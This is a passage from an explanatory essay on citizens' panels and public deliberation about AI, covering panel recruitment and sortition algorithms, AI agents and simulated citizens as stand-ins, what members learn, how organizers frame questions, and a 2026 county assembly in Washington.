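A freelance translator who loves her work can translate ten pages a day without AI, at $30 a page. Her rivals start using AI and cut their price to $10. She remains free to refuse, but at that price her income falls from $300 a day to $100. If she starts using AI too, a survey will record that she chose to delegate.

AI researchers may already feel a similar pressure. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, cited by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. A team that declined to use agents on principle would struggle to keep up with one that valued them so highly.

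Competition has always forced people to change how they work, and the translator's customers gain from lower prices, so her loss alone doesn't justify a rule. The case for a rule is stronger when competition leads everyone to a result that hardly anyone wants. For instance, each hospital might let doctors approve AI diagnoses a little faster than its rivals do, until nobody is really checking them. A hospital that slowed down alone would fall behind, though all of them might welcome a rule that made them all slow down.

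### When the human alternative disappears

Individual choices can also remove options that other people rely on. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a telephone line with human staff, and 200,000 customers each call it once, at a cost of $5 per call. If 90% of them switch to a chatbot and the company still has to spend the same amount to staff the line at all hours, each remaining call costs $50. The company will probably close the line, even though the remaining 20,000 customers never agreed to that and those who switched didn't intend it.

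This is already widespread in customer service. *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of a bill on the subject by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that most businesses now rely mainly on chatbots to handle customers' concerns. It describes customers caught in "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, which it says is especially harmful when the matter is urgent or sensitive, such as a disputed debt or a health problem.

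The bill is now law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, PYMNTS reports in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses must let customers request a human on their website during business hours, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day, according to FKKS's *California legislation end of session check in*. They must also tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. The EU has also adopted a right for shoppers to ask for a human, Wilson reports in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*.

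An earlier version of the Californian bill gave businesses only five minutes. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favors free markets, accepted that customers find it hard to reach a person but called the time limits too rigid. The longer limit in the final law partly meets that objection.

California's law lets people use chatbots and doesn't limit which customer service tasks a chatbot may do. But it took a legislature to preserve the choice of talking to a person, since no customer could have done so alone. The law covers only private businesses, so it doesn't help a Californian who calls a county's non-emergency number and wants to talk to a person.

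## Are the panels representative?

Fishkin's case for citizens' panels works only if a panel closely resembles the population. The same is true of the best reply to Lafont's objection that following a panel means deferring to it blindly. A 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland is a useful test because its organizers published figures on who dropped out between the invitation and the meeting.

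### From 7,000 addresses to 40 members

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized the assembly with the University of Geneva and describes the recruitment in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person was asked by letter to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and to say whether they would give up two weekends in November for an assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and free on all four days. The organizers drew 40 members from these volunteers, who made up about 2.5% of those contacted.

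| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University-level degree** | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| **On the right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10)** | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| **On the left (0–3)** | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| **Living in the canton of Vaud** | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Graduates and people from Vaud, where the assembly met, were more likely to volunteer than other respondents, and people on the political right were less likely to. The draw's largest effect was on the share of graduates. If the panel had mirrored the volunteers, about 20 of its 40 members would have had degrees, but only 15 did. Graduates made up a smaller share of the panel than even of the survey respondents, probably because the organizers based their targets partly on population statistics.

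The draw did not increase the right's share of the panel. Three of the 37 members who gave a political position were on the right, compared with about four if the panel had matched the respondents. In a group this small, a single refusal could account for that difference. The cantons were represented even less evenly. Jura supplied eight members and Neuchâtel three, although Neuchâtel has more than twice as many residents.

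These figures also leave out the roughly nine in ten people who never answered the letter. The organizers suspect that short deadlines and the technical subject put some of them off, especially those who felt they knew little about AI. If so, the largest distortion may have come from who chose to reply.

### Drawing a panel with quotas

The Swiss organizers weighted the draw so that volunteers from under-represented groups had a better chance of a seat and the panel would probably come close to its targets. Many organizers set strict quotas instead, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. With either method, the volunteers can't all have the same chance. If graduates volunteer more often than other people, each graduate who volunteers must have a lower chance than other volunteers.

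How unequal the chances become depends on the algorithm that draws the panel. Suppose nine people volunteer for a panel of two. One member must be a graduate and the other a non-graduate, and one must be left-leaning and the other right-leaning. Six of the volunteers are left-leaning graduates. The other three are a left-leaning non-graduate, a right-leaning graduate and a right-leaning non-graduate. Only seven pairs meet the quotas: the right-leaning non-graduate with any of the six left-leaning graduates, or the left-leaning non-graduate with the right-leaning graduate.

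A simple algorithm might start with the seat that has the fewest candidates, picking one of the two non-graduates at random. Half the time it picks the right-leaning one, and the other seat must then go to one of the six left-leaning graduates. Each of those six therefore has a 1/2 × 1/6 chance of being chosen, or about 8%.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, introduced an algorithm called LEXIMIN that compares whole panels instead. It makes the lowest chance that any volunteer has as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. In the example, it gives each of the seven pairs a chance of one in seven:

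| Volunteer | Seat by seat | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| **Each left-leaning graduate** | 8% | 14% |
| **Left-leaning non-graduate** | 50% | 14% |
| **Right-leaning graduate** | 50% | 14% |
| **Right-leaning non-graduate** | 50% | 86% |

Real pools are much larger, and the differences can be larger too. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN on ten real panels with an older method that filled seats one at a time. The older method came from the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of being chosen was 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

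The older method mostly shut out people who combined several over-represented traits. Such people volunteer more often, but not often enough to even out their overall chances. Flanigan and colleagues calculate that the unluckiest would typically have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of people accept an invitation.

LEXIMIN can reward volunteers for lying about themselves, because it can give some profiles a high chance of a seat, such as the 86% in the table. If one of the left-leaning graduates claimed to be a right-leaning non-graduate, his chance would rise from 14% to 42%. The panel could then consist of two left-leaning graduates while meeting every quota on paper. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces the problem to the way LEXIMIN raises low chances without regard for high ones. Limiting only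 the high chances is no better, because it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

A newer algorithm gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) tested it on 86 real lotteries, and it could draw a panel in 78. It gives individuals less equal chances of selection than LEXIMIN does. In the 47 lotteries where they could compare the methods, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected averaged 3.4%, against 8.0% under LEXIMIN. But LEXIMIN chooses from only a few of the possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always, or never, be picked together.

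de Azevedo and Gölz also removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked whether the panels happened to meet them anyway. Panels from their algorithm did so more often. For some traits, none of the panels that LEXIMIN could choose would have met the missing quotas. This matters because organizers leave most traits out of their quotas, and can only hope that chance will take care of them.

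All these algorithms distribute seats among volunteers, but the argument from equality was about everyone the decision binds. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) proposes correcting for people's willingness to take part. If 4% of graduates volunteer but only 2% of non-graduates do, each non-graduate volunteer would get twice the chance of a seat that a graduate volunteer gets. The correction can only work for traits that the organizers record.

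### Sampling error

Even if everyone who received a letter agreed to serve, chance alone would make a small panel differ from the public. If a share *p* of the public supports a proposal, about 95% of random samples of *n* people will show support within this distance of *p*:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When the public is evenly split, *p* is 0.5, and the margins are as follows:

| Members | Margin of error | Likely support on the panel |
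|---|---|---|
| **29** | 18.2 points | 32% to 68% |
| **40** | 15.5 points | 35% to 65% |
| **503** | 4.4 points | 46% to 54% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, which soon becomes expensive. The median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members, and three-quarters of the panels have fewer than 78 (Spada and Peixoto, 2025, *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*).

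The margin matters most for close votes. Suppose the county's panel votes 65% in favor of letting the bot take noise complaints. With 100 members, the margin is about 9 points, so most residents would very likely have agreed after the same sessions. With 40 members, the margin is about 15 points, and support among residents could be barely above half.

Several handbooks recommend that a panel adopt only proposals with about 80% support. Spada and Peixoto note that this rule is appealing because a majority of the public would still agree even if support were almost 30 points lower among the public than on the panel. But a high threshold also favors the default outcome, which for AI may be keeping a system the county has already bought.

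These margins apply to members' opinions before they talk to one another. Afterwards their opinions are no longer independent, because one persuasive member can sway everyone at a table. Spada and Peixoto therefore argue that learning what the public would conclude after deliberating would require running several separate panels and averaging their results. This is feasible when every panel ranks the same options, as in a deliberative poll, but much harder when each panel writes its own proposals.

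The Swiss organizers ran only one panel. The 39 members who completed an exit survey reported, on average, a more favorable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4. The high neutrality rating makes it less likely that the organizers pushed members toward this view, but a second panel with different speakers and personalities might have shifted less, or in the opposite direction.

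### Why a larger panel does not cure self-selection

Self-selection distorts a panel when the people who agree to take part have different views from those who don't. The distortion could be large, because usually few of the people invited accept. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 panels for which the OECD's database had a usable figure.

Suppose half the public supports the county's bot, but supporters find the subject more interesting, so 3% of them volunteer and only 2% of opponents do. If the county writes to 7,000 people, 105 supporters and 70 opponents will volunteer. That makes 175 volunteers, almost as many as in Switzerland, and 60% of them support the bot.

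A panel of 40 drawn at random from these volunteers would show about 60% support, give or take 15 points, a range that includes the true figure of 50%. If the county sent out more letters and drew 503 members, the panel would still show about 60% support, but the margin would shrink to 4 points and the range would no longer include the true figure.

Quotas for education would remove this error only if opinions about the bot were closely tied to education. If supporters were keener to volunteer than opponents among both graduates and non-graduates, a panel with the right number of graduates would still have too many supporters.

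### Traits that quotas miss

Organizers can't set quotas for every trait. Spada and Peixoto imagine a panel that must cover two sexes and five groups each for age, income, education and region. That makes 1,250 combinations (2 × 5⁴), so the panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from each. The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* points out that someone therefore has to choose which few traits a panel should match, and that this choice is partly moral and political.

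Attitude to AI seems an obvious criterion for selecting a panel on AI. EPFL could have used it, since its questionnaire asked how people felt about AI's effect on society. Of the 734 respondents, 37% were positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral. But the draw used only age, sex, education and political position. EPFL AI Center reports attitudes to AI for the respondents but not for the volunteers or the members, so the published figures don't show whether enthusiasts or worried people were more likely to volunteer.

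Such a quota is hard to set because nobody has an official count of attitudes to AI. The UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, in 2017, balanced its members by how they had voted in the referendum, for which its organizers had the official result. The Swiss organizers would have had to rely on their own survey, which most people did not answer.

Quotas cannot correct for willingness to give up weekends, because everyone on the panel has it. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Jacquet (2017) of why people refuse to join panels. Some had clashing schedules or preferred to concentrate on their private lives. Others disliked public meetings, doubted their own competence, felt alienated from politics or expected the panel to change nothing. People with the last two reasons may well have distinctive views about whether to trust a county to use an AI system.

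The Swiss members voted regularly, most had jobs, and their households generally had enough money or some to spare. The organizers took the regular voting as a sign of democratic commitment, but it could also be because politically active people are more likely to volunteer. Pay and childcare can bring in some people who would not otherwise take part. Compulsory service might bring in more, but American juries, where service is compulsory, still tend to over-represent people who are white, older and more educated.

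### People who never receive a letter

Some people affected by a decision have no chance of being invited. Electoral registers leave out many immigrants and homeless people, and other lists have their own gaps. In the county, the missing people might include recent arrivals whose accents the software handles badly.

A panel's proposals can also affect people outside the area it recruits from. The Swiss assembly invited nobody from the German- and Italian-speaking regions, but it addressed some of its proposals to the federal government, whose rules also bind those regions. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Marcel Salathé, the center's co-director, hopes to extend the process to the whole country. Even a national panel would leave out most of the people affected if it persuaded a developer to change a model sold worldwide.

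A global assembly could include them, but many countries lack reliable lists of their residents. The organizers of an earlier global assembly used satellite imagery to help distribute invitations at random. This method reaches people who aren't on any list, but the panel still consists only of those who accept the invitation.

Spada and Peixoto conclude that supporters should stop justifying panels by their representativeness. They would rather use panels to include groups that existing institutions neglect, or to keep organized minorities from dominating a decision. The county could, for instance, give residents with strong accents 10 of the 40 seats instead of the 4 their share of the population implies. Such a panel would be more likely to notice how the bot fails these residents, but its vote would no longer be an estimate of what the public thinks.

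That seems a good exchange for a panel that advises, but it is riskier for one that decides, because people may accept a decision only if they believe the panel resembles them. Spada and Peixoto themselves cite an experiment by Germann (2024) in which even a small drop in representativeness made citizens see a panel as much less legitimate.

### AI agents that speak for people

Someone who won't give up four days might spare a few minutes to brief an AI agent that takes part in their place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind with 746 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant went through three processes in random order, and each process divided a budget among four priorities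 in AI safety:

- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- **Agent representative:** an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate.

The researchers measured how satisfied participants were with each process and how fair they found it. Participants were most satisfied with direct discussion and least satisfied with the single AI. Agent representatives closed 68% of the gap between those two in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% appears to come from one of three satisfaction measures. Based on the effect sizes in the paper, the agents closed about 58% and 40% of the gap on the other two.

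No participant talked to another human, so the study did not compare agents with a citizens' panel. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. But the study did not test whether an agent reached the conclusion its owner would have reached after hearing the arguments, which the county would need to know.

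Agents could also bring back the inequality that a lottery removes. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates among agents representing invented people, and measured how close each final budget came to what each person wanted. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Influence also depended on the underlying model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the most influential of the five tested. Residents who wrote more effective instructions or had access to a better model would have more say.

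Agents may also make people sound more alike than they are. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where agents deliberate for absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from general notes about a user were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (average similarity was 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical), though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. A panel of such agents could have thousands of members and still lack the variety that Landemore's argument relies on.

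### Simulated citizens

A cheaper alternative is to replace the people on a panel with simulations of them generated by a language model. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether the simulated opinions match those of the people being imitated, and whether they change as real opinions do.

Researchers first gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points on average. The simulation also didn't reliably predict which groups were more supportive of a policy. In 110 comparisons between groups, it got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with ten ties. Quotas for age or education would be of little use on a simulated panel, since adding a simulated older person would not add older people's views.

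The researchers then simulated a real deliberative poll, held in South Korea in 2017, on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the poll's first survey, giving each agent one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated the test with six language models.

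| Share in favor of finishing the reactors | Real panel | Simulated panels |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| **After reading the arguments** | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| **After discussion** | 59% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority against the reactors, whereas the real panel favored finishing them. The models correctly stated the real result when the researchers asked them directly. Agents that saw nobody else's contributions ended within 9 points of those that debated, so the debate itself had little effect.

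The simulation was simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations and questions. The agents also had only five facts about each person, so their failure doesn't show that an agent would fail after interviewing someone. But the failure is strong evidence against replacing a panel with a model given only its members' demographics.

Jang and colleagues think simulations are more promising as a way to collect arguments, since their agents gave varied reasons on both sides. The county could run a simulation before its panel meets to look for points the briefing missed. No one has tested whether those would be the points real residents care about.

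## Do members learn enough to judge well?

A panel that mirrored the county perfectly could still misjudge the bot. Skeptics doubt that a few weekends can make lay people competent. Competence can mean that members know more at the end than at the start, that their opinions follow from reasons, or that another panel given the same question would reach the same answer. A panel can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, members might learn a lot from a one-sided briefing and still judge wrongly, and a second panel that read the same briefing would probably make the same mistake.

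### What members know afterwards

Asking members whether they learned anything is the simplest way to find out, but it produces weak evidence. After one American public assembly on AI, nearly all the participants said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does, according to Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. Some of them might have said the same beforehand, and people who have just given up their time like to think they got something out of it.

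An experiment in Norway provides stronger evidence because it had a control group. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, including Fishkin, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll held in 2022. The poll asked whether AI should help with three decisions officials make about people: where refugees should settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. The researchers drew about 24,000 names from the population register and recruited 207 people, of whom 118 discussed AI and 89, the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage. Everyone answered the same survey about AI before and after. News about AI, or answering the questions twice, should affect both groups equally, so the researchers could attribute any further change in the AI group to the event.

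Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes a short event, with five hours online and some reading beforehand. Participants rated their own knowledge on a five-step scale from "very good knowledge" to "no knowledge at all". The AI group's ratings improved by 0.4 to 0.5 of a step, both for AI in general and for how officials currently settle refugees and choose people on sick leave. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

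Such ratings don't show whether the members had their facts right. A clear briefing can make people feel well informed even when they have misunderstood it, and only a quiz with right and wrong answers would reveal the misunderstanding.

Support for using AI rose too. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the averages on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral:

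| Decision | AI group, before | AI group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Settling refugees** | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| **Inviting people on sick leave** | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| **Granting parole** | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

At the end, members still distinguished between the tasks, supporting AI least for parole. But their support rose by nearly the same amount for all three, by between 0.8 and 1.0 points once the control group's small changes are subtracted. The stakes differ greatly, since a mistake about parole can keep someone in prison, while one about a meeting wastes an afternoon. If members had weighed each use separately, one might expect support for at least one to change by a different amount. The even rise looks more like a general warming towards AI.

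The experiment also can't show that knowledge caused the support. The same five hours may have taught people about AI and, separately, made them trust the experts explaining it. Education matters for learning too, and 61% of the people who came had a higher education, compared with 36% of those who were invited but stayed away.

### The poll on Colorado's AI law

In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a larger poll about an actual law, the Colorado AI Act of 2024. The act dealt with AI systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's proposals. They considered AI in the workplace, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal responsibilities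 of developers and deployers. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

These numbers limit what the poll can show about the people whom the law would have protected. Suppose opinion is evenly split and researchers compare only the final answers of members and controls. The difference has to be larger than this to stand out from chance:

1.96 × √(0.25/*members* + 0.25/*controls*)

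That is about 9 percentage points for the national groups and 18 for the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise, but the poll is still a much better guide to how Americans in general respond to the arguments than to how Coloradans do.

The act never took effect. Colorado first postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Meanwhile the governor had convened industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new framework. That framework became the basis for a much lighter law, which the state passed in May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) compares the two laws. The new one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination",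 though existing laws against discrimination still apply. Deployers no longer have to assess a system's impact before using it or keep a written policy on its risks. They must still tell people before using software to help make an important decision about them. Anyone the decision goes against can correct inaccurate data and ask a human to review the decision. In July the Federal Trade Commission suggested that federal law might override even this version.

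Seven months after the poll, part of what its members had studied was obsolete. Their views on whether an employer should warn applicants about its software still apply, because both laws require notice, but Colorado no longer requires the impact assessments they also gave views on. A panel on the county's bot could guard against this by recording why it wanted each condition, so that officials could apply the reason when the details changed.

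### Did they change their minds for good reasons?

People may change their minds in a discussion because they heard a good argument, because they want to fit in, or because someone sounded sure. Surveys taken before and after can show that people changed their minds, but not why. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the reason in whether members swap places with one another on the range of opinion.

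Suppose four residents rate the county's bot from 0 to 10, and their discussion could end in either of two ways:

| Resident | Before | After, if everyone drifts to the middle | After, if they reconsider separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **B** | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **C** | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| **D** | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both discussions end with ratings of 3, 4, 6 and 7, so the average and the spread are identical. But in the first, every resident moves halfway to the average and their order stays the same. In the second, A becomes a supporter and D develops doubts.

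A statistic called Kendall's τ (tau) captures the difference. It takes every pair of people, counts the pairs that kept their order, subtracts the pairs that reversed it, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four residents make six pairs. In the first discussion all six keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, three keep it and three reverse it, so τ is 0. (Real surveys also have ties, which need a small adjustment.)

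Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll was about virtual worlds and involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. The 2023 poll was about AI chatbots and involved about 1,500 people. Members changed places more than the control groups on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. When the control groups answered again, their opinions had generally moved closer together. Members' opinions moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others, so members were not all just drifting towards the middle.

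That result could have causes other than learning. The members talked in separate online rooms of about 5 to 12 people. If every room had followed its most confident speaker, some rooms would have moved up and others down, and the overall order would have changed just as much. Confused people who answered the second survey almost at random would also have lowered τ.

Transcripts from a third poll, on political reform, climate and the economy, provide a little evidence. The poll involved 617 people at American colleges and universities in 2021. Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 statements for the position they took, how well the speaker justified it, and whether the statement added anything new. Groups moved further towards a proposal when their members voiced more support for it, and this link was stronger in groups that gave better justifications. New information did not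 strengthen the link to a comparable degree. Even people who hadn't spoken on a topic tended to move with their group, though slightly less.

This fits the hope that reasons persuade people, but the third poll had no control group. A group already warming to a proposal would also have spoken up for it more. The justification rating counted examples and anecdotes too, so on the county's panel, a vivid story about a bot that missed a heart attack would score well whether such failures happened once or every week.

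### Would another panel give the same answer?

Two equally competent panels can reach opposite conclusions because different people were selected. Suppose 60% of residents would support the bot after deliberating, and the county randomly selects two panels of 41 people. The panels would vote in opposite directions about 17% of the time, even if every member judged perfectly. With 70% support, they would do so less than 1% of the time. Real panels probably disagree more often, because members influence one another.

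The Norwegian researchers held their event twice, in June and September 2022, with different participants. Average support for AI did not differ significantly between the rounds. That is reassuring, but their test pooled answers from before and after the discussions, so it could have missed a difference in how much each round changed people's minds.

Other researchers have varied the format. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on Stanford's online platform, where software manages the discussion. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three. A trial in Nepal, where participants had only audio and faced more technical problems, had mostly similar results. The order in which people think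 and talk may not matter much either. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system guided some participants through reflecting on their views before they met. Their views moved 0.42 points on a seven-point scale at that stage, compared with 0.24 in the control group. The control group's views then moved more during the discussion, and the overall direction of change was the same in both groups.

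*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans, who never met one another, to chat with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects from taxes to chatbots. The policy conversations lasted only ten minutes on average, but support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The conversations about travel had no such effect.

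If chatbot users, without a group or a panel of experts, change their opinions in a similar direction to panel members, the arguments themselves probably account for part of the change. But the shifts only tended to match, and a county would need closer agreement before treating two panels as interchangeable. Shared bias could also explain the similarity. The experts who prepare briefings and the texts used to train AI models may both lean towards the opinions of educated people, in which case members and chatbot users would have moved towards the same prejudice.

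Talking to other people did affect one result. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the earlier polls, but not in the chats. A chatbot may be able to supply the arguments but not the experience of hearing them from someone on the other side.

Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* also reports on separate panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, in which a total of 1,545 people were asked identical questions about chatbots. These panels can't serve as repeats of one another, because Brazilians and Germans may disagree for reasons unrelated to how well either panel judged. Simulating a second panel would be cheaper, but Jang and colleagues found that simulated Koreans could not reproduce the first panel.

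### Whoever sets the question and picks the experts

The strongest objection to panels is that the organizers shape the answer before the panel meets. None of these trials tested that objection, because they changed the members, the format or the moderator. Researchers would have to change the question, the briefing or the witnesses to test it.

A Danish consensus conference in May 2003 shows how these choices can matter. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body, ran the conference and asked the panel about environmental economics, which puts a price on things such as clean air so that officials can compare a policy's costs and benefits. The subject was already political. A right-of-center government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute for this kind of analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted.

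The sociologist Anders Blok attended the conference, and his paper *Experts on public trial* (2007) traces the panel's report back to what its members read and heard. The board wanted to avoid a shouting match for and against the method, so it asked about strengths and weaknesses. The briefing opened on the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. The panel concluded that the method was a useful tool if officials met certain conditions. Blok thinks the framing helps explain this conclusion, because the members were free to reject the method outright but the briefing made that seem unrealistic.

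A briefing written on the assumption that the county will use the bot could likewise keep residents from asking whether the money would be better spent on two more dispatchers. The people answering a question can also find it too narrow, and the scope of Snohomish County's panel on AI drew complaints.

The choice of witnesses also mattered. Nine of the 19 experts had trained as economists, and seven of those specialized in the method under discussion. But the most influential witness may have been an environmental sociologist. Her points about ethics, and about treating people as consumers when they are also citizens, reappeared almost word for word in the panel's report.

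She also drew the economists into an argument about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 3%, damage worth $1 million in a hundred years counts as about $52,000 today, and at zero it counts in full. When she suggested zero, the economists had to respond, and their answers showed the panel how much they disagreed among themselves. The members put that disagreement in their report and asked for an agreed rate, because they worried that analysts could otherwise manipulate the results.

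Critics can take this as proof that one eloquent witness had too much influence over the panel. Blok had no access to the members' private discussions, so he could only infer her influence from the text. His own, more favorable reading is that the members noticed a real weakness that the economists had treated as a technical matter, and ended up more skeptical than the government. After the conference, the board's project coordinator said that members had lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns, while some of the economists complained that the members wouldn't listen.

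On either reading, the report might have been quite different if the board had not invited the sociologist. Blok also finds it curious that the board invited no ecological economists, although several worked in Denmark. Ecological economists question some of the assumptions of environmental economics, but nobody knows how the panel would have responded to them.

Sponsors may have a reason to frame the question narrowly. *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) observes that European policy documents often treat public unease about a technology as a problem and public dialogue as the solution. A sponsor with that attitude wants a panel to end the controversy, so it will prefer to ask how to use a technology rather than whether to use it. There is more reason to suspect this motive when an AI company sponsors the forum. The paper also cites critics who ask why policymakers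 should want consensus more than a clear account of where people still disagree.

### Safeguards against steering

Danish consensus conferences already use the usual safeguards. A planning committee of six to eight experts from different fields approves the briefing and proposes witnesses, and the members choose which of those witnesses to hear.

The 2003 conference suggests that a mixed list of witnesses works, at least when the experts challenge one another in front of the panel. A single neutral expert would not have given the members the same reasons to doubt the economists. Blok thinks the most useful witnesses understand both the technical and the ethical side of a question. In his view, the representatives of an ethics council and a nature organization made less impression because others could dismiss their concerns as vague. For the county, such a witness might be a dispatcher who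 has tested the software or an engineer who has studied how it handles accents.

Outside review of the briefing helped less. The planning committee approved it with the assumption that environmental economics would grow in influence still in place, perhaps because everyone on the committee shared that assumption. Reviewers who all expect the county to buy a bot may not notice the same expectation in the briefing, which is a good reason to include opponents of the purchase in the advisory group.

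The members' right to call their own experts is valuable but often limited in practice. The Danish members chose from a prepared list. People are also unlikely to ask for an ecological economist if they have never heard of one. In Norway, each small group voted on two questions for the experts but did not choose who would answer them. One remedy is to let outside critics suggest witnesses directly to the members, including people the organizers turned down.

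There is better evidence about moderators. On Stanford's platform, software gives each speaker up to 45 seconds and privately encourages quiet members to talk. The Finnish trial found similar shifts with and without human moderators, so the human moderators probably weren't steering the discussion. The software can still influence the discussion, however, by suggesting that a quiet member raise an argument the group has neglected. This makes the discussion more balanced only if the list of arguments the software draws on is balanced.

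To test for steering directly, the county could divide 100 members at random into two panels and have a different advisory group choose each panel's witnesses. If both panels let the bot take the same calls, residents would have less reason to think that the witnesses had decided the outcome. With 50 people on each panel, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between their votes, so only a larger gap would suggest that the choice of witnesses had changed the result.

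## What citizens have said about particular tasks

In May and June 2026, a citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, just north of Seattle, spent three weekends considering how the county government should use AI. The assembly is a good test of whether a panel can give answers precise enough to act on, because even a representative and well-informed panel can produce a report that nobody can use.

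### Why the county asked

Two members of the county council, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, had worked together to ease partisan division since the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. According to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald, Civic Genius noticed them because of this work. Civic Genius is a non-profit program that was looking for places to hold assemblies. In July 2025, the council voted 3 to 1 to hold an assembly on AI.

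Local reporters had meanwhile used public records to show how officials in Everett, the county seat, and in Bellingham, further north, relied on chatbots. Cascade PBS's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* opens with a letter ChatGPT wrote for Bellingham's mayor, supporting a Native American nation's application for a grant to help crime victims. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, credits this reporting with starting the assembly. But The Herald dates the stories to late August, a month after the council's vote. If both dates are right, the reporting drew attention to the assembly but can't have prompted the vote.

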